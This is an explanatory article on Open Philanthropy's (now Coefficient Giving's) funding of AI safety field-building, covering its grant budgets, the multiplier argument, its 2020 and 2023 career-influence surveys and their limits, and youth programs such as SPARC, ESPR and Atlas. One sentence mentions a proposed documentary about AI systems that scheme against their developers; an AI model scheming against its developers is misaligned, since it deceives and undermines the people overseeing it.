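# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety training programs, student groups and career changes

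## What Open Philanthropy funded, and the argument for it

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing harm on a very large scale. It spends some of its AI money on research and policy work. Much of the rest goes to people who might do such work one day: teenagers at summer programs, students in university groups, graduates on research fellowships, and professionals who need a few months' income while they change fields. One team specializes in these grants and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

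Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It later changed its name to Coefficient Giving, largely, it said, because it wanted to work for many donors besides the couple, and it turned its program areas into funds that others can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Good Ventures still provided roughly four-fifths of the money in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger put that year's total at over $1 billion, with a little over $200 million from other donors.

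### Capacity building and the talent funnel

Open Philanthropy uses "capacity building" for grants that increase the number and skill of people working on a risk, rather than grants for the work itself. Grantees and critics more often say "field-building". The grantmakers Rose and Bergal give the fullest definition in their August 2024 call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. ("Transformative" AI would change civilization at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.) They wanted projects that bring new people into the field, including people from outside computer science, support those already in it, or add to the public discussion. An academic lab probably would not get funding for its experiments under this heading, but it might for a mentorship program or a workshop. Rose and Bergal acknowledged that the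 line between capacity building and other work can be unclear.

Rose and Bergal divided the category into training programs, events, groups, media and a remaining set that includes career advice, discussion platforms and shared offices. The projects they imagined funding included a retreat for law students, a London meetup for mid-career professionals and a documentary series about AI systems that scheme against their developers.

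Most of these projects sit somewhere along what people in the field call the talent funnel: the sequence of stages from first hearing of AI safety to a paid job in it, with people dropping out at each stage. Ordered roughly by the age at which people meet them, the stages Open Philanthropy paid for are:

1. summer programs and scholarships for high school students, such as the European camp ESPR;
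2. university groups, where students run reading groups and retreats for other students;
3. career advice, mainly from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours;
4. courses and bootcamps, such as those of BlueDot Impact and ARENA;
5. research fellowships, above all MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors;
6. grants to individuals for study or a change of career;
7. placements in policy jobs in Washington.

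Few people go through all of these programs, but Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, came closer than most. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes his account. He attended ESPR at 17 or 18. At Cambridge he joined the student group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what does the most good. In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours, which put him in touch with people doing AI safety research. He had expected to go into finance and nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but he took three AI safety internships instead, and then a job at Anthropic.

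A program's counterfactual impact is the difference it made compared with what would have happened to the same people without it. Nanda's story shows how hard this is to determine. He had been reading about these ideas online since he was 14, and he already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to, but he said he had lacked the push to contact them. If the summer camp, the student group and the career advisers each counted him as a success, one career would appear three times in the evidence. Yet none of them could show that he would be a trader today if it alone had not existed.

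### The team and its budget

The Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team makes these grants. Global catastrophic risks are threats that could kill or harm people worldwide, which for this funder mainly means advanced AI and engineered pandemics. Bergal, who works on the team, said in March 2026 that it had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking capacity. She listed its largest grantees as MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley research center Constellation, BlueDot, the London research center LISA, the journalism program Tarbell, 80,000 Hours, events run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, and a number of university groups.

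The capacity-building team's $150 million is about as much as each of the two neighboring teams spent. Berger reported $157 million for technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The AI governance and policy team directed over $140 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job advertisement. Roughly a third of the three teams' combined spending therefore went through capacity building, though this share is uncertain because the governance team also funds some field-building.

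The $150 million also covers more than AI training. In the same advertisement, Coefficient Giving asked the team both to strengthen the fields working on transformative AI and to support the wider ecosystem concerned with global catastrophic risks, including biosecurity. The Centre for Effective Altruism, for example, runs conferences and supports groups for a movement whose members also care about global poverty and farm animals. Coefficient Giving's page for its cross-cutting fund, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, describes support for career changes, academic research and projects that strengthen effective altruism. Bergal gave no breakdown of the figure. She said the team is now mostly focused on AI, so AI probably accounts for the larger part, though any estimate of its share would be a guess.

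### How the money grew

Claire Zabel ran the team from 2018 to 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*. Its early grants were small by later standards. In September 2019 Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $1,755,921 for its general costs and for regranting, in which the Centre would choose local community builders to fund. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which grew out of a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". It then added $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, career development and a speaker series, according to the text of its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* grant. Students around that initiative started MATS as a side project.

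Berger explains this pattern by saying that there was hardly a field to fund in the first years. His organization lacked talented applicants and a clear idea of what to do about AI risk, so it put its AI money mainly into talent pipelines and young research centers. These grants felt highly speculative at the time.

Open Philanthropy expanded this work in 2021. Zabel and Bergal issued a call that year for outreach and community-building projects. *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* (Rose, 2022) described the call as meant for work that looks good on a longtermist worldview, which holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The team was then called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Open Philanthropy (2022) also reported major grants in 2021 to two video makers, Kurzgesagt and Should We Studio,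 for films on effective altruism and related ideas. Claire Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, listed four team members, including herself. She explained that the funder's other longtermist teams tried to make progress on the problems directly, while hers tried to increase the number of people who could.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy made over $650 million in grants across all causes, its largest annual total up to then. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the longtermist side had expanded significantly and had used open calls to find hundreds of grants to individuals and small projects. Open Philanthropy also ran its own undergraduate scholarship program, for which it set aside $1,469,137 in June 2022.

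In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud. Its charitable arm had quickly become a major funder of the same longtermist and effective altruist organizations, and many of them suddenly lost money they had been promised. Open Philanthropy held no investments in FTX, but it now had many applicants who had lost FTX funding, and its own capital had shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. It paused most new longtermist commitments for some weeks. Staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous eighteen months, together with some made by FTX's funders, and set a new cutoff. Grants making up between 40 and 70 percent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending in that period would have met it. Open Philanthropy also opened a program for FTX Future Fund grantees hurt by the collapse.

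The higher bar shrank the team only briefly. By the spring of 2024, the team had dropped effective altruism and longtermism from its name, and its program page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, showed more than 1,080 grants totaling over $350 million since the program began. In August 2024, a call specifically for AI and a separate program for events on other catastrophic risks and effective altruism replaced the 2021 outreach call. Bergal thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that they now more often encounter the subject directly.

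The $150 million of 2025 is more than two-fifths of everything the team had given up to the spring of 2024, assuming that the funder counted the same kinds of grant both times. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* gave an expected total of over $500 million for 2025 for its whole division on catastrophic risks. The 2026 advertisement gives an expected total of around $1 billion and adds that the division is short of people, not money.

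### The multiplier argument

The usual case for spending so much on bringing people into the field, rather than on research, is the multiplier argument, which holds that recruiting another capable person does more good than doing the work oneself. Bergal compares a researcher who spends a small amount of time on research with one who spends it getting an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of the friend's life. If careers last 40 years and persuading the friend takes one year, the researcher and friend together contribute 79 years of research instead of 40, which is Bergal's "almost a factor of 2".

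She calls this the naive case and says that it depends on two premises: how good the researcher's own work would have been, and how easily one can persuade people of similar talent. A little notation helps to see what each premise does. Suppose one year of recruiting brings *n* people into the field, and the recruiter really changed the path of a fraction *c* of them. Each of those adds *T* years of work that would not otherwise have happened, and a year of a recruit's work is worth *v*. If a year of the recruiter's own work is worth *w*, recruiting is the better use of the year when

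*n* × *c* × *T* × *v* > *w*.

The numbers below are invented, apart from one that comes from a real recruit.

| Case | *n* | *c* | *T* | *v* | Gain | Cost (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The equally talented friend | 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| A student group, on cautious guesses | 2 | 1/4 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| The group only speeds people up | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The organizer is an exceptional researcher | 2 | 1/4 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
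| Only the next three years matter | 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The friend is an extremely favorable case, with a gain forty times the cost. If every term is cut to something a skeptic might accept, the student group's gain is still two and a half times its cost. The gain no longer exceeds the cost if the group only sped up people who were already on their way into the field. The half year in the third row is a guess by Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who told Bergal that fellow students at Oxford had perhaps made her take AI safety seriously six months sooner. She added that this led to her first summer fellowship, so six months may understate the effect. At the other extreme, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. An average over recruits like these two depends heavily on how many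 people like Hobbhahn it includes, so small samples will give very different answers.

Bergal's case rests mainly on the second premise. Her team surveyed people in or near the field, and 60 percent of the 2023 respondents named a program it funded among their top four influences. The surveys persuaded her that cheap, repeatable interventions do change careers. She has less support for the first premise and says she has no rigorous method for comparing direct work with capacity building. Still, she has a strong intuition that many of the marginal hires at places such as the research nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, or on Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help lead a capacity-building organization and would do more good that way. When she asked Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, he said he did not know how many of those people have the ability, but thought that any who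 do should seriously consider it. The fourth row of the table covers the opposite case, people who are much better at research than at running programs and would do more good as researchers.

Readers of Bergal's essay first questioned whether newcomers would have enough time to contribute. One reader, who expects AI to match top human experts by 2028, guessed that half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with the AI systems doing the same research. In the table, shortening *T* from ten years to three reverses the result. Bergal accepted the point for high school students. For everyone else, she answered that she has often seen people go from first contact to useful work in under a year, so *T* would stay above zero even if AI arrives soon. Her reply is fair for the people she has seen but weaker for the average participant, who also has to find a mentor and an employer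 with an opening.

The arithmetic so far leaves out two more possible problems. The first is that recruits may give up useful work. Another reader asked why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI at all, and described meeting dozens of people who felt pressured to do so. Strictly, *v* should be the value of the new work minus the value of the old, and that difference may be small or negative for someone already good at a useful job.

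The second is that *v* may be negative because the recruit ends up making AI more powerful rather than safer. One commenter noted that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of early efforts to build concern about AI risk. The commenter thought anyone who counts them should probably conclude that capacity building has done strong net harm to date. Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity building for the companies must also credit it with the whole movement that worries about catastrophe, and that without the movement the world would face the same risks with less understanding of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had made much the same defense but still found the net-harm view pretty plausible. He thinks some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, he asks whether a program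 funnels people into places where the incentives favor building stronger AI or gaining personal power, or into places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. Bergal would also judge each intervention separately.

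## How the funder measured what changed people's careers

The multiplier argument depends on how often a program changes someone's career. Open Philanthropy tried to measure this in 2020 and again in 2023 by asking people in or close to the field how they had got there. Their answers are still the main evidence the capacity-building team offers for its work as a whole.

### The 2020 questionnaire

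Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take part, and 217 did. They included people working on AI risk, biosecurity, or the growth of effective altruism and related communities, and many who had not yet chosen among these areas. Zabel managed the project and her colleague Eli Rose carried it out. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they wanted to know which efforts had helped people into the careers that the funder's longtermist staff valued most, so that they could choose grants better.

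Zabel and Rose did not sample at random but asked advisers in each field to name people whose careers promised to do an unusual amount of good. As a rough test, advisers should be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person in the field. Zabel and Rose also looked for people whose promise had become clear to the advisers only since mid-2017, because they cared more about programs' current work than their work years earlier. Some of the advisers worked at organizations that appeared in the questionnaire.

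This produced a narrow group. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61 percent had studied at one of fifteen top-ranked universities, and 39 percent held a doctorate or were working on one. Open Philanthropy offered each person $200, or a donation of that size, to complete a questionnaire that it expected to take two hours but that probably took closer to three.

Respondents first answered open-ended questions, listing anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do beyond what was typical of people like them, such as siblings or school friends. Each then picked the four factors that had mattered most. The resulting 867 entries included a conversation with a particular person, medical school and a generally altruistic outlook. Just under half had a clear connection to effective altruism or related ideas.

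Later in the questionnaire, Open Philanthropy listed 34 organizations, bodies of writing and meeting places, and respondents marked how each had affected them. Staff converted the marks into "impact points", giving 1 for slight help, 3 for help and 10 for a lot of help, and the equivalent negative scores for hindrance. Respondents could use each of the two extreme marks at most three times. If someone chose both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for the same organization, staff averaged −1 and 3 to get 1.

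Let *p*(*r*, *i*) be the points that respondent *r* gave to influence *i*, and *w*(*r*) a weight for that respondent. The influence's share of all the credit was then

*S*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*r*) *p*(*r*, *i*) ÷ Σ *w*(*r*) *p*(*r*, *j*),

where the upper sum runs over respondents and the lower one over respondents and every influence *j*. On the unweighted count each *w* is 1, so an organization that helped ten people a lot scores 100 points, the same as one that slightly helped a hundred people. On the weighted count, *w* was the funder's guess at how much good the person's career would do. Most weights came out below 100 and a few were much larger. Open Philanthropy kept them private and warned that they were very uncertain.

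Because of the weights, the points measure influence on careers that the funder already thought valuable. OpenAI did much better on the weighted count because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. They answered before some of them left to found Anthropic. Someone who believes that working at OpenAI did harm would count the same answers as negative.

Impact points were one of four measures. Open Philanthropy also counted how often each influence appeared among the four top factors, how many respondents mentioned it anywhere in the open-ended part, and how often respondents put it among their top three from the list of 34. It suggested giving the measures about equal weight because none was clearly best. Their rankings differed. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second on the measures that used the list, but 13th or 15th on the open-ended ones. Student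 and local groups ranked first or tied for first on the open-ended measures, but fourth or seventh on those that used the list.

Staff looked closely at 50 questionnaires. About a fifth of those respondents had named an organization, a piece of writing or a group among their top factors, then passed over it for another once they saw the list. One explanation staff offered is that people who see a name and the question "did this help you?" sometimes answer whether they like it instead. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own place in the ranking, because respondents may have been crediting it for programs it paid for, and because it ran the survey and could see who had given each answer.

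### Where the credit went in 2020

Organizations got most of the credit among the 34 listed influences. The result changed when Rose added conversations and other direct contact with particular people, which he could do for only one of the measures.

| Kind of influence | Share among the 34 listed influences | Share once individuals count too |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 60–70% | about 40% |
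| Contact with specific people | not counted | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |

Some answers could fit in more than one of these rows. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that he probably owes his job to a talk with Buck Shlegeris in a hot tub at a retreat for AI safety students. He had come to the retreat through the Harvard AI safety group, and he later joined Redwood through MATS. Someone sorting his answer into the table could reasonably credit Shlegeris, the student group or MATS.

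Before the survey, Zabel and Rose thought it plausible that a handful of efforts had done more than 100 times as much as the rest. In the survey, the best-scoring influences got only about 40 times the impact points of the worst, and none got more than a tenth of the total. This is some evidence against funding only a few top efforts. But the scale limited the spread of scores, because nobody could rate one helpful influence at more than ten times another. The list also included only efforts prominent enough for the funder to think of, and it left out projects that had reached nobody. Open Philanthropy did not adjust the scores for what each program cost, so they don't show where a grantmaker's next dollar would do the most.

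80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and student and local groups scored well on nearly every measure. So did the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center, and the writings of three people: its director Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Peter Singer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s. Some authors scored as well as or better than whole organizations.

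University groups received 65 to 75 percent of the credit given to groups. Respondents named 66 groups of all kinds, but those at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40 to 55 percent. Rose thought this might mean that much more could be done at places such as MIT and Princeton, though he noted that some groups outside those four universities were much younger. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, so part of what helped them was the experience of organizing, which few members get.

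The four universities' lead is harder to interpret when the survey's respondents are compared with university size. MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates in 2019, against roughly 12,000 each at Oxford and Cambridge, yet it supplied 7 percent of respondents and they supplied 8 percent each. An MIT undergraduate was therefore about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one at Oxford or Cambridge, although groups at the four universities had received the vast majority of the credit among top universities. MIT may attract more people who would work on AI anyway. If so, the number of successful people a university produces is a poor guide to what its student group did, and credit from those people may be too.

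The survey's respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20, on average, and 9 percent had heard of them by 16. When Open Philanthropy asked what age would have been best for them to hear of these ideas, the average answer was 16. Many said they would have chosen a different degree if they had heard earlier, and only five people wished they had heard later. Open Philanthropy took this as a point in favor of outreach in high schools, even after allowing for people's tendency to remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to their present views than they were. However, people who heard the ideas at 16 and found them off-putting were unlikely to be invited to take the survey.

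### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023 and got 329 responses. It approached employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. Bergal published a summary in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and her 60 percent figure comes from this survey. Respondents named their top four influences without a list in front of them, which avoids the worst of the prompting problem of 2020. Staff then sorted the answers into categories, with some subjective judgment. These are some of the rows:

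| Influence | Respondents who named it in their top four | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| ESPR, the summer camp | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

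The 60 percent figure counts everyone who gave at least one of four places to a funded program, so it is not the programs' share of the credit. Bergal's full published list, which includes books and blogs that the team did not fund, adds up to about 426 mentions, excluding sub-rows. With four places each, 329 people could have made 1,316 mentions, so roughly two-thirds of the places went to rarer answers or personal ones such as "my partner", or were left blank. Similarly, in 2020 only about 38 percent of the top-factor entries named a specific person or one of the 34 listed influences.

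The bottom rows are based on very few respondents. Even if the sample had been random, which it was not, six respondents out of 329 would be compatible with a true share of about 1 to 4 percent. The table gives no basis for ranking MATS above or below ESPR or Atlas.

### Success stories and the missing comparison

In both surveys the funder questioned mainly people who had made it into the field or looked likely to. Rose described the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories" and expected them to reveal little about people who had started toward this work and turned away, or who might have started under other conditions. Some respondents did report bad experiences. Organizations and writing associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong, drew negative answers more often than the others. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey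 2020*, an open survey of the movement with about ten times as many respondents, 13.2 percent said personal contacts had been a negative influence on their involvement, and 9.6 percent said the same of 80,000 Hours. But these people were also still close enough to effective altruism to take its survey. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in this work, acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey, so its judgment that few people give up after one bad impression is mostly a guess.

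A made-up example shows why the missing people matter. Suppose 200 students go through a campus reading group, ten of them later take jobs in AI safety, and all ten name the group as a top influence. If two of the 200 would have taken such jobs without the group, it changed eight careers, but if nine would have, it changed only one. In the multiplier calculation, *c*, the fraction of recruits whose path changed, would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. All ten could give the same survey answers in both cases without being mistaken or dishonest, because they did get started in the group.

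Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that one of the funder's career grants and a fellowship at the research center GovAI were very important to his career. He said he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway, but that the programs made him useful much sooner. Both programs would get full credit for him in a survey of top influences. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked respondents whether something else might have had the same effect, but it didn't use the answers in any of its four measures.

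Recruiting respondents through the programs pushes the numbers up further, because someone whom a program has just put forward as one of its alumni is likely to remember the program. Bergal says that the 2023 team found its respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do capacity building. Open Philanthropy was stricter in 2020. It let 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, use its questionnaire to evaluate their own work, but left the people surveyed for that purpose out of its analysis.

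Estimates of 80,000 Hours' influence can depend heavily on who is surveyed. In a 2022 survey that 80,000 Hours ran of its own users, 61 percent said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruist resource. In the open survey by Rethink Priorities, 37.1 percent counted its website among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Among Open Philanthropy's 2023 respondents, 20 percent put the organization in their top four. The figures are not directly comparable because the questions differed, and people select more answers from a list than they give unprompted. Still, the highest figure came from people who were already using the service, as one would expect.

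Respondents knew that the survey came from Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the programs and might one day fund their own work. Bergal acknowledges that this may have led them to think of funded programs. She says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she does not publish the corrections or a corrected version of the 60 percent figure.

### Old answers about a changed field

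A program's effects also take time to appear in surveys like these. Despite the effort to find recent arrivals for the 2020 survey, the typical respondent had first heard of effective altruism or a related idea in 2015, and Rose thought that most of the recorded effects dated from 2015 to 2018. Bergal says the 2023 answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, and she warns against treating them as current evidence about which influences matter most.

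MATS is the clearest case. Its first cohort began in the winter of 2021–22 and had five fellows, according to Coefficient Giving. Six people named it in 2023, more than were in that whole cohort. A program this small and new could hardly have scored much higher, however good it was, so its 2 percent is almost no evidence about whether Coefficient Giving should now spend so heavily on it. The summer programs have a similar problem, since many students who attended a camp in 2021 were still at university in 2023.

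Limiting people to four answers also hides programs that come late in a chain of influences. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, listed seven influences on his career for Bergal in order of importance. The first four were his university's effective altruism group, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a workshop in Berkeley and a piece of fiction by Yudkowsky. An online reading group run by MATS came fifth, and the program's research phase came last. Under the rules of the 2023 survey, he would not have recorded MATS at all, although he says the reading group led to the research phase, which started his career.

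Coefficient Giving appears not to have published a later survey, and Bergal was still relying on the 2023 one in March 2026. Neither survey covers the record $150 million in grants that the team made in 2025.

In its guide, 80,000 Hours reports that "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field cited a field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. It leaves out the survey's date, how Open Philanthropy found the respondents and the risk of priming. 80,000 Hours was itself the second most common answer in the survey, and its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, as it disclosed in *Grantmaking for AI safety*. To estimate how many careers one course provider is responsible for, the guide assumes that the courses made each graduate now working in the field about 10 percent more likely to join it. The surveys could not have supplied that number, because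 it requires comparing two groups and Open Philanthropy questioned only one.

### What a comparison group would add

The most direct way to estimate the missing number would be to follow applicants to a program that has more good candidates than places. Staff could compare the people they narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group were working on AI safety two or three years later. Student groups rarely turn anyone away, so for those, staff could compare similar universities before and after a group started. Both approaches would include the dropouts and avoid relying on participants' memory or gratitude.

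Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would be difficult. If a fellowship takes 40 people and eight more of them enter the field than otherwise would have, chance could produce a difference that large fairly often when the comparison group is also 40. Evaluators would have to pool several cohorts, and the program might change in that time. Many rejected applicants would also join another program with the same funder, so the comparison would measure what one fellowship adds to the others and miss their combined effect.

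Applying to a program can change someone even if they are rejected. Kidd included on his list of seven an unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, because preparing it introduced him to thinkers who later shaped his work at MATS. In a study of the center's applicants, he would be in the comparison group, as someone the program had not reached.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to finding out where former applicants work. The honoraria for the 2020 survey came to at most $43,400, and this would take far less of applicants' time than a three-hour questionnaire. Rose said that Open Philanthropy treated the results of the surveys it did run as one input among many when it made grants, which seems fair. The results are good evidence that many people now in the field passed through these programs and valued them, and they gave the funder useful leads,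 such as the importance of student groups and direct conversations. They are much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of how many careers changed.

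## Summer programs and scholarships for high school students: SPARC, ESPR and Atlas

High school students were the youngest people Open Philanthropy paid to reach. They were around the age at which respondents to its 2020 survey wished they had heard about effective altruism. It funded three programs for them: SPARC in the United States, its European counterpart ESPR, and the Atlas Fellowship, which combined a summer program with $50,000 scholarships. It gave the three about $16 million in total, more than half of it to Atlas.

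### SPARC and ESPR

SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a two-week camp for high school students. It had run for three years without full-time staff when Open Philanthropy first supported it. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016) lists five key people, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and Anna Salamon, who directed the Center for Applied Rationality, SPARC's legal sponsor. Everyone except Salamon worked on the camp for free, and its 2015 budget was about $90,000.

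The students typically had exceptional mathematical ability, and many had scored highly in national or international competitions. The classes went well beyond mathematics. SPARC also had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In its proposal, SPARC promised to emphasize AI, correcting biases in one's own thinking, and choosing a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety research as a primary consideration. Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would cover AI's effects on society.

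Open Philanthropy's grant of $304,000 over two years paid for half of a logistics manager's salary, along with alumni events and travel, and let SPARC build a cash reserve. Open Philanthropy wanted to free SPARC's volunteers for other work, some of which it considered important. It also hoped the camp would interest some of the most mathematically talented young people in the country in effective altruism and AI risk. It said it could not easily assess a three-year-old program whose students were still in school, so it relied on its high opinion of the instructors and the students' evident talent. Its main reservation was about management at the Center for Applied Rationality, which would supervise the new manager. Open Philanthropy planned to follow up on five questions about the manager's work and SPARC's fundraising, but none about what the students went on to do.

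Open Philanthropy also put $120,000 into EuroSPARC, an eight-day European pilot in 2016. This became ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, a two-week workshop for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy described the curriculum as varied and usually connected to science or mathematics, and expected the program to orient students toward problems the funder considered important. ESPR later separated from the Center for Applied Rationality, and Open Philanthropy then funded it directly.

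| Program | Date of grant | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | May 2016 | $304,000 over two years |
| SPARC | January 2018 | $560,000 over two years |
| SPARC | August 2022 | $700,000 over two years |
| SPARC | August 2024 | $180,000 |
| ESPR | 2016 (pilot) | $120,000 |
| ESPR | May 2017 | $340,000 over two years |
| ESPR | between 2017 and July 2022 | $510,000 over two years |
| ESPR | probably after July 2022 | $4,715,000 |
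| Atlas | March 2022 | $5,000,000 |
| Atlas | December 2022 | $1,800,000 |
| Atlas | April 2023 | $2,000,000 |

Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) and *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022) give the dates of SPARC's 2018 and 2022 renewals, and its *CFAR* (2017) gives the date of ESPR's 2017 grant. ESPR's $4,715,000 grant is larger than all the other grants to the two camps combined. Open Philanthropy intended it partly to fund a London residency program for ESPR alumni. In July 2022, EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* listed only the $510,000 grant, so the larger one probably came later.

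Open Philanthropy stopped funding SPARC in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) calls the last payment an "exit grant" but gives no reason for it. The likely reason is that Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of smaller causes, which together made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and reportedly included work connected with the rationality community. Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched it too thin, and that its decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

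### Atlas's first year

Atlas was much more expensive. In March 2022, the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the announcement of a $50,000 scholarship and a summer program near San Francisco for the most talented high school students in the world, in a post titled *For high schoolers*. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder wrote in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* that they wanted about 100 students aged 14 to 19. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* lists another $5 million from the FTX Future Fund.

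Atlas Fellowship (2022) outlined a three-stage application process in a guide for people who wanted to publicize the program. Applicants filled in a written application that took less than an hour and then a longer one that took three to five hours, and Atlas invited the best to an interview. It also offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later accepted. One reader of the launch post worried that this would encourage glowing references for weak candidates. The organizers replied that nominations only helped them find applicants and did not affect admission.

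Atlas looked for intellectual ability, curiosity, independence and a willingness to change one's mind. It counted olympiad medals, original research and an SAT score of 1500 or more as signs of ability, but encouraged people without them to try the questions anyway. A typical one concerned four people analyzing one another's genes. Brett has gene A and is analyzing Carmen's genes, while Carmen is analyzing those of Darius, who lacks it. Applicants had to say whether anyone with the gene is analyzing someone without it, although they do not know whether Carmen has it. (The answer is yes. If Carmen has the gene, she is analyzing Darius, and if she lacks it, Brett is analyzing her.)

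In 2022, Atlas ran five 11-day programs, four in Berkeley and one near Oxford. It reported 111 fellows from 18 countries. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which summarizes the organization's tax filings, lists 106 participants and a cost of $2.9 million. That is too little to include 100 scholarships of $50,000. If it covers the programs alone, each place cost about $27,000, or about $77,000 with a full scholarship. ESPR's camp cost roughly $4,250 per student in 2017, assuming that its grant that year covered most of the costs.

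### The case for starting so early

The founders argued that many of the world's problems lack talented people working on them, while much of the world's talent is in high school, busy with activities meant to impress colleges. They wanted to give these students money and peers so they could start working on something important.

Some supporters made a more financial argument. An 18-year-old earns very little but may earn a six-figure salary five years later. If earnings roughly track how much good a person could do, $50,000 is a small price for changing what a very able person works on for decades. One fellow, whom Atlas had since hired as a junior counselor, applied this to AI. Perhaps 60 of the fellows planned to study computer science, mathematics or a related subject, and the fellow believed that fewer than 500 people worked full-time on aligning AI with human intentions. On those numbers,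 five recruits would increase the field by at least 1 percent.

Both versions assume that a program can permanently change a teenager's direction. A skeptic pointed out that many people lose interest in effective altruism after first encountering it, and suspected that younger people do so more often. Olympiad medalists also have many other attractive offers by the time they finish university.

### The dispute about the money

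In February 2023, a former SPARC student whom Atlas had turned down posted *Why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The critic noted that SPARC and ESPR had attracted talented students for close to a decade without such scholarships, and guessed that $25,000 would have attracted 80 to 90 percent of the same applicants. The critic estimated that each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000 including the venue and instructors, a little more than the tax filing suggests, and thought the same money could save more than 20 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation.

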